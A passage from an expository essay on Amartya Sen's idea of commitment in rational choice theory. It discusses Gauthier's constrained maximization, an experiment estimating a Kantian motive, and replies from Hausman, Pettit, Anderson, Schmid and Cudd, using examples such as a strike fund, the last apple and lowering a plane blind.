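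Sen can answer the charge of contradiction, because the two orderings clash only if both are preferences in the same sense, and he argues that they need not be. One ranks the outcomes by how good they are for the player, and the other guides what she does. Macintosh is right, though, that this gives a self-interested player no reason to go first. The gain to both players is a good reason for people to encourage such behaviour in one another, as Sen recommends, but a player who adopts it must have some motive besides her own payoff.

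Hammond explores another solution, which changes people's beliefs but not their payoffs. Some people act as if their own cooperation made others more likely to cooperate, though they know that it doesn't. Hammond shows that enough such people could sustain cooperation. He also notes that universal cooperation is not always best. For example, it is rarely best for every citizen to vote, because beyond some point extra votes are not worth the trouble. A player who asks "what if everybody did that?" may therefore need a subtler rule than "always cooperate".

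### Measuring the Kantian motive

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, tried to separate a Kantian motive from concern about who ends up with more. At Tilburg University, 136 people played 18 games for money. Six were prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other could respond. Each participant stated what they would do in either role and what they expected others to do.

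On average, 30 percent cooperated as first mover. As second mover, 31 percent cooperated if the first mover had cooperated, and 6 percent if the first mover had defected. Assurance clearly matters, but it is not enough for most people, since 69 percent of second movers defected even when they knew the first mover had cooperated. The gain from defecting matters too. Half of the second movers returned cooperation in a game where defecting would have gained them 5 points, compared with 15 percent in a game where it would have gained them 45.

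The experimenters used a trust game to show how a Kantian differs from someone who is merely kind. The first mover can stop the game, which gives each player 30 points, or invest. If she invests, the second mover either keeps most of the proceeds, leaving her with 10 and himself with 90, or shares them, so that both get R. If she is sure that he would keep the money, it should not matter to her whether R is 50 or 70, however much she cares about other people's payoffs, because she does not expect either of them to receive R. It can matter to a Kantian who would share if she were the second mover, because she considers what would happen if both of them played as she does.

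Van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that each person puts a weight κ on the payoff she would get if both players used her strategy, and a weight 1 − κ on the payoff she actually expects. They also included terms for disliking being behind or ahead. They estimated κ at 0.10 for one representative person, after leaving out 24 people whose choices the model explained badly. When they sorted people into two or three types, every type had a κ between 0.09 and 0.15, and none was purely selfish. When they assumed that people dislike risk, their estimate for the representative person was 0.20.

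A weight of 0.10 is small. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1, and mutual cooperation gives each player 1 more than mutual defection. Someone whose only social concern is the Kantian one would therefore cooperate only if κ were greater than 1 − κ, or above one half. In the two-type model, the type that made up 38 percent of the players also had a κ of 0.10, yet its members defected at every decision point in 84 percent of their prisoner's dilemmas. The Kantian motive seems to be common, but usually too weak to produce cooperation without other motives.

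### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that a readiness to cooperate benefits the person who has it. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits him most. A constrained maximizer joins fair and mutually beneficial cooperation with people she expects to cooperate too, even when she would gain more by defecting, and she defects against everyone else. Because other people can often tell the two apart, she gets chances to cooperate that he doesn't.

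Gauthier sets the payoffs at 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u₂ for mutual cooperation, u₁ for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator while being recognized as a constrained maximizer herself.

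Both sorts of people get u₁ when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer gains an extra u₂ − u₁ with probability rp, when she meets another of her kind and they recognize each other. She loses u₁ with probability (1 − r)q, when a straightforward maximizer fools her. A straightforward maximizer gains an extra 1 − u₁ with probability rq, when he fools somebody. Her disposition therefore pays better than his if

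rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)qu₁ > rq(1 − u₁).

Dividing both sides by rq(u₂ − u₁) and rearranging gives

p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁/(r(u₂ − u₁)).

If u₂ is 2/3, u₁ is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3. Two constrained maximizers must then be more than three times as likely to recognize each other as either is to be exploited by a defector. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, the ratio must be more than 11. The disposition benefits a person only where enough other people already have it and are fairly easy to recognize.

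Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) refined the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation and still found it defective. He argues that it may apply only to a single person entering a population that follows fixed rules. This is a serious limitation because Gauthier wanted to show what rational people would do among others who also choose rationally, and nobody can take r as given if everyone is choosing a disposition.

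Public goods raise a further difficulty, since somebody often has to contribute first. Eroğlu (2026), in *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, argues that going first can be rational if the contributor expects those who benefit to reciprocate. But the first contributor then needs some assurance about the others, as the players in Sen's game do.

Even when a disposition benefits the person who has it, acting on it may be irrational. A shopkeeper might profit from a reputation for chasing every thief, whatever the danger, but he would still be foolish to run across a motorway after a stolen chocolate bar. Macintosh makes this objection to Gauthier. Once the other player has cooperated, the constrained maximizer has gained all she can from her disposition and would do better to drop it and defect. If she can't drop it, it forces her to cooperate without making cooperation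 rational. If she can, other players will foresee her defection and won't cooperate with her.

Gauthier replies that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it, even when a different act would benefit her more at that moment. This explains why a person would want to be trustworthy, but it doesn't explain why she should still judge the disposition by its value before the other player moved, now that she knows acting on it will leave her worse off. So the reply doesn't answer Macintosh's objection for anyone who thinks that reasons for acting must come from what the act will achieve.

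Gauthier's maximizers need not be selfish, but he justifies the constraint by showing that it gets them more of what they already want. Sen denies that the constraint needs this justification. In the 1977 essay he calls it arbitrary to exclude every consideration except self-interest from a rational assessment of what to do. He cites the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who argued that if a utilitarian has to explain why anyone should sacrifice her own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, an egoist also has to explain why she should sacrifice a pleasure today for a greater one in the future.

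If Sen is right, Anna's loyalty to her workmates can be a good enough reason for her to cooperate with them, whether or not loyalty benefits her. He has less to say to someone who feels no loyalty and wants to know why she should cooperate anyway. Gauthier was trying to convince that person.

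## Can rational choice theory make room for commitment?

Near the end of *Rational Fools*, Sen separates the idea that rational people pursue their own interests into three claims: that they judge acts by their consequences alone, that they judge each act by itself without asking what rule it falls under, and that they count only the effects on their own interests.

Someone acting from commitment may reject any of these claims. Anna might keep a promise to a dead friend, though nobody will be better or worse off for it. She might buy a ticket on a tram with no inspector because she thinks passengers should pay, though one fare makes no difference to the tram company. Or she might give to the strike fund because the strikers need £100 more than she does. An argument against one of these acts need not apply to the others. For example, a utilitarian who judges every act by its effect on everybody's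 happiness rejects only the restriction to one's own interests.

Sidgwick's comparison between other people and one's own future calls that restriction into question, even though the restriction may seem to need the least defence. Sidgwick thought the comparison especially awkward for followers of David Hume, who held that the self is only a bundle of experiences. If Hume was right, why should one part of the bundle care more about a later part than about somebody else's bundle?

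An egoist can reply that her future self, unlike a stranger, will still be her. But she is assuming that only a person's own future gives her reasons to act, and she has to defend that view as much as an altruist has to defend hers. Sidgwick's comparison doesn't prove that anybody has a reason to help strangers.

### Whose goals guide a choice?

Sen's *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985) separates three assumptions about the self that economists tend to treat as one. Anna could violate each in a different way.

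| Assumption | What it means | How Anna could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | Her welfare depends only on her own consumption and other features of her own life | The strikers' hunger makes her miserable |
| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is her own welfare | She wants the strike to succeed even if she loses by it |
| Self-goal choice | Her own goals alone guide each of her choices | She thinks the strike is a mistake but joins it because her workmates want it |

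Most economists can give up the assumption of self-centred welfare, since they can put other people's welfare into a utility function. Many can also give up the self-welfare goal and let Anna maximize something other than her own good. Self-goal choice is much harder to give up, and in 1985 Sen said that commitment can violate it too.

A prisoner's dilemma between unselfish people shows why Sen went so far. Suppose Anna raises money for mosquito nets and Ben raises money for eye operations, and neither wants any of it for themselves. Each can advertise, which mostly takes donors from the other. If neither advertises, each cause gets £3,000. If both do, the advertising costs leave each with £2,000. If only one does, that cause gets £4,000 and the other £1,000. Guided only by their own goals, both advertise, and each cause gets £1,000 less than if neither had, so they are caught in the same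 dilemma as two egoists.

The dilemma would disappear if Anna and Ben came to care equally about both causes, because holding back always raises the total by £1,000. Sen suggests that they might hold back even without caring equally about both, because each recognizes that the other's goal matters to the other. He connects this with living in a community and identifying with its members. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, quotes his claim that "the broadening of the goals to be pursued" cannot capture this kind of commitment.

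### Norms and the last apple

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) deals with people who care about how an outcome comes about. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. She gets the same chair either way, so a ranking of chairs cannot explain her behaviour. Sen considers two ways of representing it. Her preferences may depend on who chooses and which other options are available, or she may rule out some options with a self-imposed constraint and then choose among the rest.

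The example of a guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two shows how both methods work. Let x be taking nothing, y taking one apple and z taking the other. She picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, and no single ordering of the three options can produce both choices.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) keep the single ordering and add a list of forbidden choices. Suppose the guest ranks y first, z second and x last. The norm forbids y when the menu is {x, y}, so she has to take x. It forbids nothing when the menu is {x, y, z}, so she takes y. In both cases she chooses the highest-ranked option that the norm allows.

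An economist could get the same result by describing the options more finely. If "one of two apples" is worth 2 to the guest, "nothing" is worth 1 and "the last apple" is worth 0, she maximizes her utility by taking an apple from the bowl of two and leaving the last apple in the other bowl. A wider account of what she maximizes, or a broadened maximand, can therefore represent her choices.

If economists may invent norms freely, they can make any pattern of single choices look rational. They need only suppose that the person is indifferent between all the options and that a norm forbids everything on each menu except what she took. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on what norms may forbid, but they say that they are not recommending arbitrary ones. To explain someone's choices with their method, an economist has to know which norms that person actually follows. This supports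 Sen's 1993 argument that nobody can judge consistency from choices alone.

The two representations also suggest different things about the guest. With the finer options, she prefers going without to having the last apple, whereas with the forbidden choice, she would still like the apple but holds back, and may eat it happily if the host puts it on her plate. An economist can add another option, "the last apple, served by the host", and give it a value of 2, but only after working out why she refused the apple before.

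### Hausman's all-things-considered ranking

In May 2004 several of Sen's sympathetic critics met him at a workshop in St Gallen. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid 2005) divides his critique into three steps: commitment matters in human behaviour, rational choice theory as most economists interpret it cannot accommodate commitment, and a better theory of rational action is needed. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Philip Pettit agreed that commitment matters but argued that rational choice theory has room for it.

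Hausman's objection begins with Sen's use of the word "preference". Sometimes Sen means whatever ranks a person's options when she chooses, and sometimes he means her expected advantage. Commitment is "counterpreferential" only in the second sense. Hausman proposes that economists use the word for an all-things-considered ranking, which reflects everything a person considers relevant to her choice. Anna's sense of duty to her workmates is then part of why she prefers to give the £100. If Anna acts on her considered judgement, Hausman would reserve the name "preference" for C in Sen's table of four orderings and find other names for the rest.

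The proposal makes good sense of how economists explain choices. They usually combine what people prefer with what they believe and can afford, which doesn't require anyone to be selfish. Hausman also agrees with Sen that economists have neglected commitment, and on his definition nobody can assume that a person's preferences follow her interests.

Under this definition, preference no longer measures welfare. Anna prefers giving the money, though keeping it would leave her better off. An economist who wants to know whether she is better off has to find out why she prefers what she does. The definition also can't be used to predict what she will prefer next week. That requires an account of how her loyalties and interests combine, which is much of what Sen wanted economists to study.

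People also may not have an all-things-considered ranking of everything. Cudd points to a 1986 essay in which Sen suggested that there might not be any "everything considered" maximand, and described a rational choice as one that avoids whatever the person would reject on reflection. Suppose Anna's sister and the strike fund both have a claim on her £100, and she cannot say that either claim is stronger or that they are equal. She can still reject spending the money at a casino. Giving it to her sister or to the fund would be rational in Sen's sense, even though she has no complete ranking of her options. Hausman could allow gaps in the ranking, but then an ordinary utility function could no longer represent it.

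### Pettit and the agent's own goals

Pettit distinguishes two things Sen might mean by commitment. Commitment may modify a person's goals, as when Anna comes to want the strike to succeed. Rational choice theory can accommodate this, because she then acts on her new goal. Or commitment may displace her goals, so that she acts on somebody else's goal without making it hers. Only the second kind violates self-goal choice, and Pettit thinks it makes no sense. He argues that acting intentionally means trying to bring something about, and that whatever a person is trying to bring about is one of her goals, wherever she got it.

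Cudd puts the objection as a dilemma. If the motive for a committed act lies outside the agent, the act does not seem really hers. If the motive lies within her, she has made the goal her own, so commitment has not displaced her own goals.

Peter and Schmid report that Pettit traces Sen's view to a flaw in the standard interpretation of rational choice theory, which he thinks Sen's critique shares. Pettit separates "phenomenal" desires, which a person feels, such as a craving for coffee, from "non-phenomenal" ones. If people think of all desires as phenomenal, someone who keeps a tedious promise seems to act on no desire of her own, because she feels no pull towards it. But she may have a non-phenomenal desire to keep it, which she forms by deciding that she ought to and shows by setting out to do so. If rational choice theory counts such desires, it can accommodate her action.

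Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, maintained the stronger claim. He praised the Chicago economist Gary Becker for broadening the content of self-interest, but objected that Becker still equated rationality with pursuing it. He argued that people can follow rules that take them beyond their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. Living among other people can give us reasons to consider their goals too, he wrote, and doing so can be part of thinking rationally.

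Sen gives an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are enjoying the sun in a window seat on a plane when the man beside you asks you to lower the blind so that he can see his computer game. You lower it, even though you think the game is silly and would rather he read the news. Sen argues that you have let the man pursue his goal without adopting it as your own.

This seems right about the game. If you had adopted his goal, you would be sorry when his battery died, and you might lend him your charger. If you only gave way to him, you could be pleased to raise the blind again. The two attitudes lead to different behaviour, so an economist who treated your courtesy as a wish for him to play would make bad predictions.

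Pettit can reply that you had some other goal, such as being considerate or letting your neighbour decide how he spends his time. It is hard to see how anyone could lower a blind on purpose without at least the goal of lowering it. Sen can accept this and still say that you lowered it because of your neighbour's wish and not for any project of your own. The example therefore supports Sen's point that people give weight to goals they do not adopt, but it doesn't show anyone acting without a goal.

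### Acting as one of us

Elizabeth Anderson, in a 2001 discussion of Sen's work, argues that people can find a reason for committed action by asking what they should do as a group. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player who asks "What should I do?" will defect. If the players see themselves as a group and ask "What should we do?", they compare their combined payoffs, which are 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 4 if both defect. They should therefore cooperate, and each player has a reason to do her part. Anderson concludes that people have to settle who they are acting as before they can work out what is rational.

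Anderson thought Sen had failed to offer a conception of rationality in which committed action makes sense. According to Cudd, Sen replied that she had misunderstood how much the maximizing framework could accommodate. Even if it can accommodate people who act as if they had other preferences, Anderson can still ask why they should act that way. Cudd answers that people in a prisoner's dilemma satisfy their own preferences better when they act on different ones. Macintosh's objection to Sen applies here too, because either player would do better still by defecting. Anderson's "we" avoids that problem only for people who already think of themselves as members of the group.

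Hans Bernhard Schmid accepts Sen's claim about self-goal choice and explains it by shared goals. Two pianists who play a duet each want something that neither could do alone. The goal belongs to them jointly, so one pianist can act on it without acting on a purely individual goal. According to Peter and Schmid, he hopes this account will lead to a less individualistic theory of social action.

Shared goals explain the duet well, but Pettit need not object to them, because a goal that is ours is partly mine. They do not explain the plane example, in which one passenger has no wish to join in the other's game. Schmid's account makes self-goal choice look too narrow if "own" means "belonging to one person alone", but it gives less support to Sen's claim that we can respect goals we do not share.

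Cudd tries to escape the dilemma by changing what counts as agency. To be an agent, on her account, is to respond to norms. One way to do this is to consciously pursue one's own goals, which she calls autonomy-agency. Another is identity-agency, in which people act on a group's norms without making those norms their aim. Her example is a student named Anil who picks a mango to cook with. If he wants to impress his girlfriend with his authentic Indian cooking, he is pursuing his own goal. If he always cooks the food of his homeland and has never thought about it, he is acting on what she calls a tacit commitment. People also act on a tacit commitment when they wear formal suits through a Kansas summer at 100 degrees Fahrenheit because they have never questioned the practice.

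Tacit commitments plausibly guide people without being goals they have consciously adopted. But in Sen's most striking cases, people know exactly what they are doing, as Richard Dudgeon does when he lets the soldiers take him and the passenger does when he lowers the blind. Cudd accepts that once a person recognizes and embraces a tacit commitment, ordinary rational choice theory can explain why that person acts on it. Cudd's account thus makes room for goal displacement mainly where people do not reflect, while Sen wanted to show that considering other people's goals can be part of rational thought.

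### Where the disagreement matters

Part of the dispute is about words. Sen and Hausman agree that Anna would be better off keeping her £100, that she knows this, and that she gives it away for a reason she accepts. They disagree about whether to call this choosing against her preferences, and no observation of Anna could settle it. The phrase "her own goal" is just as flexible. If everything a person does on purpose shows that she has a goal of her own, nobody can violate self-goal choice, much as definitional egoism counts everyone who chooses consistently as an egoist. Pettit's claim is far less misleading, though, because it does not suggest that anyone is selfish.

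The dispute matters when the aim is to explain what people do. Suppose Anna could get five workmates to keep their promises by breaking one of her own. She should break it if her goal is for people to keep as many promises as possible, but she won't if she follows the rule "keep your promises". An economist can represent the rule as a very specific goal, that Anna keep this promise today, but must first learn that she follows the rule.

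Prediction requires the same knowledge. Cudd lists five ways of explaining behaviour by commitment, from building a reputation to following a convention without thinking, and says the standard theory can accommodate only three. She admits that having so many explanations to choose from brings a risk of ad hoc explanations and some loss of predictive value. An economist can reduce the risk by saying in advance what would change the behaviour. If Anna gives to the strike fund for her reputation, she should give less when the list of donors is secret. If she gives out of duty, secrecy should make little difference.

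Sen's point holds for welfare economics whichever meaning of "preference" economists adopt. Imagine that a council asks 1,000 residents what they would pay to save a marsh, and each says £20. Half of them enjoy walking there. The other half never go and expect no benefit, but think it wrong to destroy the marsh. The answers add up to £20,000, yet only the walkers' £10,000 measures a gain in anyone's welfare. The council may have good reasons to respect the other residents' convictions, but it should not count saving the marsh as a benefit to them.

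Questions of responsibility also depend on what counts as an agent's own goal. An official who carries out a cruel policy may say that the goal was the government's, not his. On Pettit's view, he made it his own when he set out to achieve it, even if he hated the task. Sen's view need not excuse him either, because he chose to recognize the government's goal and could have decided that it deserved no weight. A man who has absorbed his community's prejudices without noticing is a harder case. Cudd counts his behaviour as an expression of agency but would not call it autonomous unless he embraced the prejudices. Neither a utility function nor a definition of preference can settle whether others may blame him before he has had a chance to question them.
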